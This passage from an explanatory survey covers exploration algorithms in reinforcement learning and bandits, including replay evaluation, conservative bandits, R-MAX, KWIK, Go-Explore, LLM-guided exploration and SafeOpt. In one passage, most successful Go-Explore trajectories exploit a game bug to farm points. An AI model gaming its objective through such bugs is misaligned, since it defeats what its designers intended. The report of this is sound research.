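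Replay protects readers from bad new policies, but some readers have to see random articles first. By the figures above, they click about 44% less than they would with LinUCB. The same log can be used to test many candidates, though picking the best of a large number makes false acceptance more likely. Tuning on one day and testing on a later week, as Li and colleagues did, reduces that risk.

Li and colleagues also compared replay with live traffic. For a policy already running on the site in November 2009, replay's estimate of the daily click rate was very close to the real one. Testing policies that learn was harder, because editors sometimes forced an article onto the page and the log didn't record when they did. The researchers therefore divided replay's estimate by the live rate each day and checked whether different methods had similar ratios. A line fitted to the ratios for two simple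 methods had a slope of 1.019, where 1 would be ideal. For a simple method and a more personalized one, the slope was 1.113. They conclude that replay ranks methods reliably, but an error of 11% between two methods would be almost as large as LinUCB's gain.

Replay can fail in several ways:

- **One run can mislead.** Li and colleagues imagine an algorithm that looks at its first reader and then, depending on what amounts to a coin flip, always picks the good article or always the bad one. Its expected score is 0.5, but every run gives 0 or 1, however long the log.
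- **The log may lack random choices.** If the old system never showed an article to some group of readers, the log can't show how they would have responded. Replay can handle uneven odds, as long as they are known and every article has some chance of appearing, but it then has to discard more data.
- **There may be too many options.** With 10,000 videos instead of 20 articles, 40 million visits would leave only about 4,000 matches.
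- **Readers change.** *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) analyzes 45.8 million Yahoo visits over ten days and confirms that interests shifted. Replay makes this worse for a learning policy. It discards 19 visits in 20, so the policy learns from data spread over a period 20 times as long as it would need if it served the same visits live.

### Exploring on a budget

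Some companies can't afford to give much traffic to random choices or untested policies. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a firm that would like a better website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind what its current site would have earned. Call the current site the default arm and its average reward μ₀. After every round t, the expected rewards of all the choices so far must add up to at least (1 − α)·μ₀·t, where α is the share the firm is willing to risk. (This α is unrelated to LinUCB's.)

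Each round on the default arm earns αμ₀ more than the requirement, and this surplus can be used for later exploration. Conservative UCB first finds the arm with the highest optimistic score. It then uses pessimistic estimates to check whether the total reward would still meet the requirement after one more trial of that arm. If so, it tries the arm, and otherwise it plays the default. Since the pessimistic estimate for an untested arm is zero, a firm has to play the default nine times before its first experiment if α = 0.1, and 99 times if α = 0.01.

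Ordinary UCB has a worst-case regret of order √(nKL), where K is the number of alternatives and L is a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that the requirement adds a term of order KL/(αμ₀). Halving α doubles this term, but the term barely grows with time, so it matters less over a long horizon. A cruder method first accumulates enough reward to cover the worst possible loss, then explores freely. This multiplies the worst-case regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 when α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm meeting the requirement must sometimes have regret of order K/(αμ₀), so Conservative UCB is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. They tested it only in simulations, where its average regret eventually came close to ordinary UCB's.

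The requirement limits only the total loss, which is a weak form of safety. After 10,000 rounds on a default arm that succeeds half the time, an agent with α = 0.1 has 500 more successes than the rule requires. It could then fail 1,111 times in a row without breaking the rule. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) suggests health care as an application, but a good average for earlier patients doesn't help a patient who receives a harmful treatment. The requirement suits website revenue better, because gains on some days offset losses on others.

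### When greedy choice is enough

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, argue that deliberate exploration is often unnecessary because differences between people already provide exploration. Suppose a site has one article about sport and one about politics, and describes each reader by a number from −1 (only politics) to 1 (only sport). It predicts each article's appeal by multiplying the reader's number by a weight for that article. If the two weights differ, the site predicts that one article will appeal more to everyone above zero and the other to everyone below. Both articles therefore keep getting readers, and the site corrects its mistakes without deliberate exploration.

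The general condition is covariate diversity, which requires the people sent to each arm to vary in every feature, no matter how the current estimates divide people between the arms. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ·1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] must stay above some positive constant for every direction u. Here X is a person's features, and the indicator 1{…} keeps only the people on one side of the dividing line. When this condition and some standard technical conditions hold, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's regret for two arms with linear rewards grows logarithmically, which is the best possible rate.

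Yahoo's problem doesn't meet these conditions. Yahoo chose among about 20 articles, and the features included a constant, which lets the model rate one article higher for every reader. If the site underestimates a generally popular article, it may never show that article and so never correct the estimate. When Bastani and colleagues added a constant to their simulations, the greedy rule's regret grew linearly. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect at Yahoo, where clicks in the learning group often fell when they set exploration too low.

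The greedy rule still has a good record in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford in which it beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. In their own tests on medical data, it was among the best on two datasets and got stuck on a third. On a fourth, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it had the lowest regret but never gave any patient the high dose. Few patients in the data needed that dose, so ignoring it barely affected the total regret. But the algorithm was wrong for every patient who did need it, and a count of correct doses does not distinguish dangerous mistakes from minor ones.

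They suggest a compromise called Greedy-First. It starts greedy and keeps checking whether the people assigned to each arm have been varied enough for its estimates to improve at the expected rate. If they haven't, it switches to an algorithm that explores. In simulations that met the diversity condition, it never switched in 1,000 runs. With the constant added, it switched in 69 runs in one setting and 139 in another, and did better overall than always exploring or never exploring.

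### What exploration is worth over months

Clicks per visit don't measure whether readers come back next month. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) points out that short field tests may favor popular items even when recommending obscure ones would work better in the long run. Ordinary A/B tests can also understate the benefit of exploration, because when one group of users helps the system discover a good video, the system can then show it to the other group too.

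Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this by dividing both the users and the videos into two groups on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. In one group, the system reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these slots, and only its later responses counted toward its success. Over three months, the group with exploration had about 50% more videos pass each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive responses. Creators in that group also produced more videos that found an audience. Yahoo's week of logged data could not have shown such an effect, because its editors chose the articles.

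Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random part of the collection from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and fell further as they hid more videos and as time went on. They infer that adding videos through exploration would raise satisfaction, but this is less certain because the benefit may level off once the collection is large enough.

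They also tested exploration on users directly. For six weeks, a version of Thompson sampling built on the platform's neural network ranked videos for 0.3% of traffic. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users rose too. These gains came within weeks, although Su and colleagues note that exploration often lowers engagement in the short term. They suggest that exploration helped people find new interests, and that users of this service particularly like fresh videos.

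## R-MAX and the counting of known states

Yahoo could test any article by showing it to the next reader. In a world with many states, an agent may have to take a long series of correct actions before it can test an unfamiliar action, so it has to plan its exploration, and to do that it needs to know which parts of its knowledge are reliable. Two algorithms from around 2000, E³ and R-MAX, determine this by counting. The agent relies on what it has learned about an action only after trying it a set number of times in the same state.

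The corridor of 20 junctions described earlier is a chain of 20 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and another sends it back to the start. An agent that acts at random needs 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, or about two million, to reach the reward at the far end. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* compares this structure to a lock and its key, and says that the time needed for random exploration can grow exponentially with the number of states.

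### E³ and the escape from known states

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, call a state known once the agent has tried each of its actions often enough for its estimates to be accurate with high probability. In an unknown state, their agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Eventually some state collects enough visits to become known.

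When the agent reaches a known state, it builds a reduced model of the world that keeps the known states and replaces all the others with a single exit. It then calculates two plans for the next T steps. One maximizes reward within the known states, and the other maximizes the chance of reaching the exit. E³ stands for "Explicit Explore or Exploit" because the agent explicitly chooses between these plans.

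At least one of two plans must be worthwhile, either the best plan within the known states or the plan most likely to leave them. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 per step and the best policy overall would average 0.8 over the next T steps, but the best plan within the known states averages only 0.6. Runs of the best policy that stay within the known states can contribute at most 0.6 to its average, since the agent could copy them. At least 0.2 must therefore come from runs that enter unknown states. No run can average more than 1, so these runs must have a total probability of at least 0.2. The agent doesn't know the best policy, but the plan most likely to reach an unknown state must do so with at least that probability.

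For any margin α, the agent has either a plan within the known states that comes within α of the best possible return, or a plan that reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability at least α/Rmax, where Rmax is the maximum reward. Exploration can't go on forever, because each time the agent reaches an unknown state it adds a visit to that state, and each state needs only a limited number of visits to become known.

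The agent can choose between the plans without knowing the best possible return. It explores whenever its chance of escape is above a set level and otherwise exploits, which is nearly optimal by the argument above. It therefore explores everything within reasonable reach before it exploits at all. For practical use, Kearns and Singh suggest exploring with a probability that shrinks over time, such as 1/t after t actions. When exploring, the agent would follow a whole plan for reaching an unknown state, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent takes a single random action.

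### R-MAX as an algorithm

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replace the two plans with one. Their agent assumes that every unknown action pays the maximum reward, which is a stronger form of the optimism in UCB1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a model in which every action in every state pays Rmax and leads to an imaginary state that pays Rmax forever.
2. Calculate the best policy for this model and follow it.
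3. After each action, record the reward and the next state.
4. When the agent has tried an action m times in a state, mark that state–action pair as known. Replace its entry in the model with the observed rewards and the observed frequencies of the next states.
5. Recalculate the policy and continue.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, write the planning step as a set of equations. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes each reward count a little less for every step of delay. The value of taking action a in state s is

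Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′) for a known pair,

Q(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) for an unknown pair.

Here R̂ is the average observed reward, T̂(s′ | s, a) is the observed frequency of moving to state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. With γ = 0.95, every unknown action has a value of 20. If the nearest one is four unrewarded steps away, going there has a value of 0.95⁴ × 20, or about 16.3. The agent goes there unless its known actions have a higher value. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) describes R-MAX as always exploiting, because the agent always takes the action with the highest value in its current model.

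Apart from estimation errors, the model never underestimates a policy's value, so the chosen policy's value in the model is at least as high as the best policy's value in the world. The model and the world differ only on runs that include an unknown action. If those runs are rare, the policy earns about what the model predicts, which makes it nearly optimal. If they are common, the agent is learning quickly. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted the argument to cover two-player games too, where the agent can't decide in advance whether to explore or exploit because an opponent can influence which states come up.

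On the chain, one test per action is enough because each action always has the same result. Testing the wrong action in state j ends a trip of j steps. The agent tests each of the 20 wrong actions at most once before it reaches the reward, so the failed trips take at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. The successful trip takes 20 more, so the total is at most 230. Even with four tests per action, the total is at most 860. A chain of 40 states would also take at most 860 steps with one test per action, while a random agent would need about two trillion.

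### What the guarantee depends on

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX comes within 2ε of the best average reward achievable by policies with a mixing time of at most T. A policy's mixing time is the number of steps it needs before its average reward settles close to its long-run value. The guarantee covers only these policies because no learner can be expected to match a policy's long-run average sooner than the policy itself reaches it. The number of steps R-MAX needs is polynomial in the number of states N, the number of actions k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. If T is unknown, the agent can run the algorithm with T = 1, then 2, then 3, and so on.

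The agent must also recognize every state it enters, know the maximum reward, and have a complete list of its actions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) studies agents that lack such a list.

The guarantee is weak where mistakes are permanent. It compares the agent's performance with what a policy can achieve from the worst starting state, and Brafman and Tennenholtz consider it mainly interesting when every state can be reached from every other. If an untried action would wreck a robot, R-MAX will probably try it, because it assumes that the action gives the maximum reward. The guarantee still holds afterwards, because no policy could do better starting from the wrecked state.

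### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, identify the property of these algorithms that makes the proofs work, and call it KWIK after the paper's title. A KWIK learner must respond to each question with either an answer within ε of the truth or "I don't know", in which case it sees the true answer, possibly with noise. Over the whole run, the probability of any wrong answer must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" responses must stay below a fixed limit. These requirements must hold even if an adversary picks the questions, which matters for exploration because the agent's own behavior determines which situations it meets.

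Their example is a traveler choosing among three routes. The cost of each road is the sum of the costs of its features. There are three possible features, whose true costs (1, 2 and 0) the traveler doesn't know. The traveler takes the middle route, at a total cost of 13, and learns that a road with all three features costs 3 and a road with only the first costs 1. A cost of 1 per feature fits these observations and implies that both other routes cost 14, so a traveler who trusts that guess will always take the middle route.

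A KWIK learner works out which costs the observations determine. A road with the second and third features must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom route does cost 14. But the top route includes roads with only the third feature, and the observations don't determine their cost. The learner outputs "I don't know" for these roads, so the traveler provisionally assumes they cost zero, tries the top route and finds that it costs only 12.

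R-MAX fits this framework because it treats each transition probability as the bias of a separate coin and uses a bound like Hoeffding's to decide how many tosses are enough. A learner that knows more about the form of the answer can need far fewer observations. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorizes the outcome for each group may have to say "I don't know" for every one. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that knows one such pair determines the outcome can rule out at least one pair each time it says "I don't know" and sees the answer, so it says "I don't know" fewer than 90 times.

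Requiring a learner never to be wrong can make it say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a rule applies only when all of certain conditions hold, and those conditions are chosen from a list of 40. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and will make at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" about a million times.

The framework also assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers. If the bar actually has two troublemakers, the learner may confidently predict a quiet evening when only the second one is present. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes this assumption for learners that can't represent the world exactly.

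### How many tests are enough

One test per action is too few if the chain is slightly unreliable. Suppose the correct action sends the agent back to the start one time in ten. With m = 1, the chance that at least one of the 20 correct actions fails its only test is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In the agent's model, both actions in that state then lead back to the start, so there is no route to the reward. R-MAX uses only the first m results for each pair, so later successes wouldn't correct the error. The chance that at least one correct action fails all its tests falls to 18% with two tests per action and to 2% with three.

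The theory requires far more than three tests of each action. Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof sets m at (4·N·T·Rmax/ε)³ or slightly above, unless δ is extremely small. For 20 states, a mixing time of 20, a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 trillion tests. At a million steps per second, testing one action that many times would take 47 days. Kearns and Singh describe their bounds for E³ as "far too large" to show that the algorithm is practical.

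Strehl and colleagues (2009) count the steps on which an agent acts noticeably worse than the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their upper limit for R-MAX is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this is about 50 trillion steps. Their lower limit for any algorithm is only on the order of 24,000 steps when δ = 0.05. Because the gap is so large, the upper limit is a poor guide to how long R-MAX should test in practice.

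Strehl, Li and Littman (2012), in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, treat m as a setting to adjust, with a larger m producing more exploration. They also point out that R-MAX uses none of its data about an action until the m-th test. Their alternative uses each result immediately and adds a bonus of β/√n after n tests, where β sets the amount of exploration. The estimated value of an action that keeps giving poor results then falls gradually, and the agent may drop the action early. In their experiments, though, the benefit over a fixed threshold was sometimes small.

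### Too many states, and worlds that change

Counting works only if the agent returns to the same state many times. A world with 20 on–off switches has about a million states. But if each switch's next position depends only on its own current position and that of one other switch, the agent needs to learn just 80 probabilities per action, four for each switch. Li and colleagues show how to combine simple KWIK learners to exploit this structure, even when the agent doesn't know beforehand which switches affect each other.

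Continuous quantities such as position and speed have no natural list of states, so *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) tests R-MAX on a swinging pendulum by dividing its motions into grids of 25 to 100 cells. Another agent learned faster because its model generalized between similar situations, so it didn't have to explore the whole grid. Langford and colleagues developed a version of E³ for worlds where nearby states behave alike. Its learning time depends on the number of neighborhoods needed to cover the world, not directly on the number of states.

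Text is an even harder case, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows 2.5 billion texts of just two pieces. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) starts from the theory of counting visits but describes the space of states and actions in language-model reasoning as vast. Its method instead rewards longer reasoning during training, so that the model explores more within a single answer.

The agent's knowledge of a known state can also become out of date. Suppose the two actions in state 12 of the chain swap effects after the agent has learned them. R-MAX keeps choosing the action that used to work and returns to the start every time. Updating the counts wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the agent, like the greedy rule in a bandit, would keep passing over the other action, and that action's estimate would stay at zero. To recover, the agent has to discard old results or mark the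 state as unknown again.

Lopes, Lang and colleagues, in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, criticize R-MAX for measuring certainty by the amount of data rather than the accuracy of its predictions. Their agents explore according to measured accuracy and learning progress. This approach remained reliable in experiments when the environment changed, although an agent can detect changes only in states it still visits.

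### Learned simulators and language models

Many recent agents plan with a world model, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions. An agent that sees through a camera almost never gets exactly the same image twice, so its designers need a substitute for counting visits to each state. One of the two approaches that *World Models* (2026) describes is to reward the agent for visiting states where the network predicts badly, on the assumption that the agent has rarely seen them. This assumption can fail where outcomes are random. A coin toss stays unpredictable however often the agent watches it, whereas R-MAX would mark it as known after m tosses.

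The other approach makes the world model itself optimistic. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds a term to the network's training that shifts its imagined transitions toward high rewards. An adjustable weight balances this term against fitting the real data. The resulting model is optimistic like R-MAX's, but its optimism comes from training rather than from a list of untested actions.

The agent in *SOMBRL* (2025) keeps an explicit measure of its model's uncertainty and chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum of reward and that uncertainty. Its regret grows more slowly than time under certain assumptions about how smoothly the world behaves. A radio-controlled car learned a fast parking maneuver this way in only 20 trials. This is strong evidence that the principle can work outside simulations, though on a task where failed attempts don't do lasting damage.

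When trying an unknown action might cause serious harm, the agent needs another way to handle the unknown. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses pessimistic estimates of unknown harms when planning, so uncertainty counts against an action. But *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) raises the basic difficulty of learning about a new action without trying it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, its average regret and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink toward zero. The agent asks instead of running R-MAX's risky test, but this requires a mentor who knows the answer.

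Developers can also prompt a language model to identify gaps in its own knowledge. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model a summary of its knowledge and uncertainty and has it estimate how many bits of information an action would provide. Such an estimate can cover situations that no table could list, but it lacks KWIK's guarantee. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, October 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence more than one time in five. At that rate, if the errors were independent, an agent that relied on 20 such judgments would get all of them right only about 1% of the time.

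## Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

R-MAX has to visit the same state many times, but in a video game almost every screen is new. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, became a standard test of exploration in such worlds. The player guides a character through a series of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding enemies. Rewards are sparse, meaning the agent must do many things right before it receives any. According to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), the game requires exact sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards.

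Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions, had beaten people at other Atari games. Its standard algorithms scored 2,500 points or less on Montezuma's Revenge and never finished the first level, even after up to 22 billion frames of play. An average person scores 4,753. These algorithms explore by occasionally acting at random, which fails here for the same reason it fails in the corridor of 20 junctions.

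Pitfall, another Atari game, is harder because its rewards are also deceptive. It has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so the algorithms learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

### Bonuses for novelty

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) bases this bonus on a pseudo-count, a substitute for the number of visits. A model trained on the screens so far estimates how probable each screen is. If a screen's probability is ρ before the model trains on it again and ρ′ afterwards, its pseudo-count is

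N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

A screen counts as seen about twice if its probability rises from 2% to 3%, and about 20 times if it rises only to 2.1%. The bonus shrinks as this pseudo-count grows.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure novelty without counting. They give one neural network random weights that never change, and train a second network to predict the first one's output for each screen the agent sees. The second network predicts badly on unfamiliar screens, and its error is the bonus. A coin toss stops earning a bonus once the second network has learned the outputs for heads and tails, because it never has to predict which will come up.

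This method was the first to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it occasionally finished the first level. In November 2018, the best average score by any method was 11,347, according to *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018).

### Detachment and derailment

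Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why novelty bonuses didn't get further. The first is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising place. For example, an agent might start between two mazes, explore half of the west one, then wander by chance into the east one and explore all of it. By then its network may have forgotten the way through the west maze. The agent has also used up the bonuses along that route, so nothing draws it back to the unexplored half.

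The second is derailment, in which the agent's own random actions stop it from getting back to a place it has found. Suppose a room lies 200 exact actions from the start and any random action ruins the attempt. An agent that acts at random 5% of the time gets there about once in 28,500 attempts. Cutting the random share to 1% raises its success rate to 13%, but the agent then acts at random too rarely to explore much of the room once it arrives.

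*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence of derailment from a simulated robot arm that receives a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus found no reward in 2 billion frames, while Go-Explore found a way to reach each of the four shelves within 20 million. In 18 of the 20 runs that the team examined, the bonus-driven agent had touched the object at least ten times as often as it had grasped it. The agent had discovered how to grasp, and grasping still earned some of the highest bonuses, but it couldn't grasp the object reliably. The evidence for detachment is less direct, since the two mazes are only a thought experiment.

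### Remembering, returning and exploring

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has found and returns to one of them before exploring further. It groups similar screens into cells. The 2019 version shrinks each screen to a gray image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treats screens that then look identical as one cell. The archive fills up with near-duplicates if cells are too narrow, while the algorithm treats new places as ones it has already found if cells are too broad.

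The archive starts with only the opening position. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell at random, favoring those with few visits. In the 2020 version a cell's weight is 1/√(C + 1), where C is its number of visits, so an unvisited cell has ten times the chance of one with 99 visits.
2. Return to the cell by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character tends to keep going in one direction.
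4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with a saved game, the score and the actions that led there. If the agent has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

No cell's weight falls to zero, so the algorithm can still choose any cell in the archive. Favoring cells with few visits serves a similar purpose to R-MAX's optimism about unknown states. Ecoffet and colleagues trace the idea of the archive back at least to E³.

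In the corridor of 20 junctions, an agent that could save its place and always resume from the furthest junction would need two tries per junction on average, or 40 steps in all instead of about two million. In Montezuma's Revenge, this phase finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs, using random actions and no neural network.

### Training as a test

The first phase produces trajectories, which are fixed lists of actions that work only if the game unfolds exactly as before. The second phase, called robustification, tests whether a trajectory can be turned into a policy that copes with randomness. In this phase, the game starts after a random delay, and at every frame the previous action may repeat at random.

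Training begins near the end of the trajectory. Each time the policy scores at least as well from the starting point as the original trajectory did, the starting point moves back a little, until the policy can play from the beginning. The policy doesn't have to copy the original actions. To choose a final policy, the researchers tested many saved versions of the network and then retested the best one, in case its first score was partly luck.

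Only 40% of attempts succeeded when the agent learned from a single trajectory, but all five succeeded when it learned from ten trajectories from different runs. Many of the failures were therefore probably false rejections, in which unreliable training made a good route fail. Each second-phase run took about 4.35 billion frames, compared with 1.2 billion for a first-phase run. But obtaining ten successful trajectories takes about 18 first-phase runs, so exploration still used more frames overall.

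Robustification could also accept a trajectory that reliably exploits a bug, because it checks only whether a policy can repeat a result. In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring trajectory exploited a bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and keep collecting gems. The researchers had to filter out these trajectories themselves.

### Scores with and without domain knowledge

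Researchers can also define cells using facts about the game instead of shrunken screens. For Montezuma's Revenge, these facts were the character's position, room and level, and the keys it held. The final policy still takes only the screen as input. The table gives average scores under random disturbances.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method, as listed in the 2020 paper | 11,618 |
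| Go-Explore with shrunken screens, 2019 | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens, 2020 | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge, 2019 | 666,474 |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge, 2020 | 1,731,645 |

A human expert averages 34,900, and the human record is about 1.2 million. Domain knowledge multiplied the 2020 score by 40, but this overstates the gain in exploration because the levels after the third are nearly identical, so a policy that can finish the third can keep scoring until time runs out. The policies trained without domain knowledge reliably finished the first level, and in the 2019 tests one of the five also finished the second.

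Domain knowledge mattered more in Pitfall, where the 2019 version found no rewards without it. With it, the first phase visited all 255 rooms, but training on the full trajectories failed. After the researchers cut the trajectories to half their length, the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points, more than the best trajectory they had learned from. In the 2020 paper, published in *Nature* in 2021, a method that adjusts the cells automatically scored 6,954 on Pitfall without domain knowledge, just above the human average.

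Robustification doesn't always preserve the scores reached during exploration. In Gravitar, another of the 11 games in the 2020 paper, the average score fell from 13,385 in the first phase to 7,588 after robustification, under random disturbances. Go-Explore still beat the average human score in all 11 games.

### When there is no saved game to load

The results caused controversy as soon as Uber announced them in November 2018, as Irpan (2018) noted in a blog post. One objection was that a robot in the real world can't reload an earlier state. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that most robot learning already takes place in simulators, where reloading is possible, and that what matters is whether the final policy can handle randomness. This is a good answer where an accurate simulator exists.

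Reloading can also produce solutions that no policy could repeat. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy highway, and there is a bridge some distance away. Go-Explore saves its progress after every lucky step, so it will eventually find a way straight through the traffic. This route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the safe route in the archive. Robustification then fails, because the traffic is different every time.

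The 2020 paper therefore includes a version that never reloads. It trains a policy to travel to a chosen cell by following the sequence of cells that led there before. The policy receives a small reward for each cell it reaches in the sequence and a larger one at the end. If it gets stuck, its actions become more random until it makes progress, so randomness is less likely to disrupt it on familiar ground. The agent trains under random disturbances from the start and needs no second phase. The agent would rarely get through the traffic twice, so it is much more likely to learn to use the bridge. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest replacing an old route only once the policy can follow the new one reliably, though they didn't need this for the games they tested.

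With domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. Go-Explore's success therefore doesn't depend entirely on reloading, although the reloading version scored far higher. Half the time, the agent explored with its trained policy, which eventually found about four times as many new cells as random actions did. But the Montezuma's Revenge score took 12 billion frames, more than six years of play at the game's normal speed. The agent could also start a new game after every death, so the result is weak evidence about robots that must avoid breaking.

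*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) applies the algorithm to finding failures before a system enters use. The need for a simulator isn't a drawback for this purpose.

### Letting a language model judge what is promising

Go-Explore still needs someone to define its cells and decide which ones to favor. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, first released in May 2024) gives these decisions to a language model. GPT-4 chooses which saved state to return to, which actions to try there and which discoveries to keep.

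They tested it on three kinds of task. In the Game of 24, the agent must combine four numbers to make 24. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid and follows instructions, such as to put one object next to another. In the Cooking Game, it must make a meal while finding its way through rooms described in text. The table shows success rates when they replaced parts of the method.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, "put next to" | Cooking Game |
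|---|---|---|---|
| Language model makes all three choices | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every discovery kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore with visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

The model's choice of actions made the biggest difference. Its choice of where to return clearly helped in BabyAI, but with only 25 runs per task, the drop from 92% to 76% without it in the Cooking Game could be chance. The comparison also puts classic Go-Explore at a disadvantage, because it had only 250 steps in BabyAI and normally uses millions or billions. If the model wrongly filters out a discovered state, the agent can't return to it unless it comes across it again, which is a new form of detachment.

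In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, Kim and Hwang (2025) ask the model for more specific judgments. Their agent, GLoW, plays text adventures such as Zork. The model reviews the five best attempts so far and gives each important state two values, one for the score achieved by attempts that passed through it and one for what might still be possible from there. A cellar where a troll keeps stopping the player might have a low achieved value but a high potential one. The agent replays the actions that lead to its chosen state and makes three attempts from there. After each attempt, the model compares it with earlier ones to work out which actions helped.

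In 1,000 steps, GLoW averaged 73.0 points on Zork1, while Intelligent Go-Explore averaged 44.3. XTX, a Go-Explore variant that trains neural networks, reached 103.4 with 800,000 steps. GLoW beat Intelligent Go-Explore on seven of ten games and tied on one. Without the model's two values, GLoW's Zork1 score fell to 62.0, but each average comes from only three runs, and the runs varied widely. The score was also lower with one attempt per state (59.0), because the agent had nothing to compare, and with five (59.3), because it could move to a new state only a few times.

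Zork is also a famous game with walkthroughs online, so the model may already have known some of the solutions. Kim and Hwang report the highest score in each run, and Lu and colleagues count the solutions their agent discovers. These results are comparable to those of Go-Explore's first phase, since neither method trains a policy to repeat its discoveries under random disturbances.

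## Tuning a flying quadrotor with SafeOpt

A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, can crash within seconds of a bad change to its control settings. Go-Explore could reload a saved game after every death, but a crash may destroy a real aircraft. A limit on total losses, as in conservative bandits, would still permit a crash once the agent had accumulated enough reward to offset the loss.

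In this case, an option has to pass a check before the agent first tries it, whereas in the earlier cases the agent tried an option and then decided whether to rely on it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that makes this check by using the results of past trials to predict how badly similar settings could perform.

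### How SafeOpt decides what it may try

SafeOpt searches for the setting x with the highest performance f(x). The function f is unknown, and measurements of it are noisy. Every setting SafeOpt tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. The user must supply at least one setting known to be safe, so that the first trial is safe.

The algorithm models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. This gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, tried or untried. A formula called the kernel determines how much a result at one setting affects the predictions at another, usually based on how close the two settings are. SafeOpt assumes that the true performance lies within μ(x) ± β·σ(x), so a larger β makes it more cautious.

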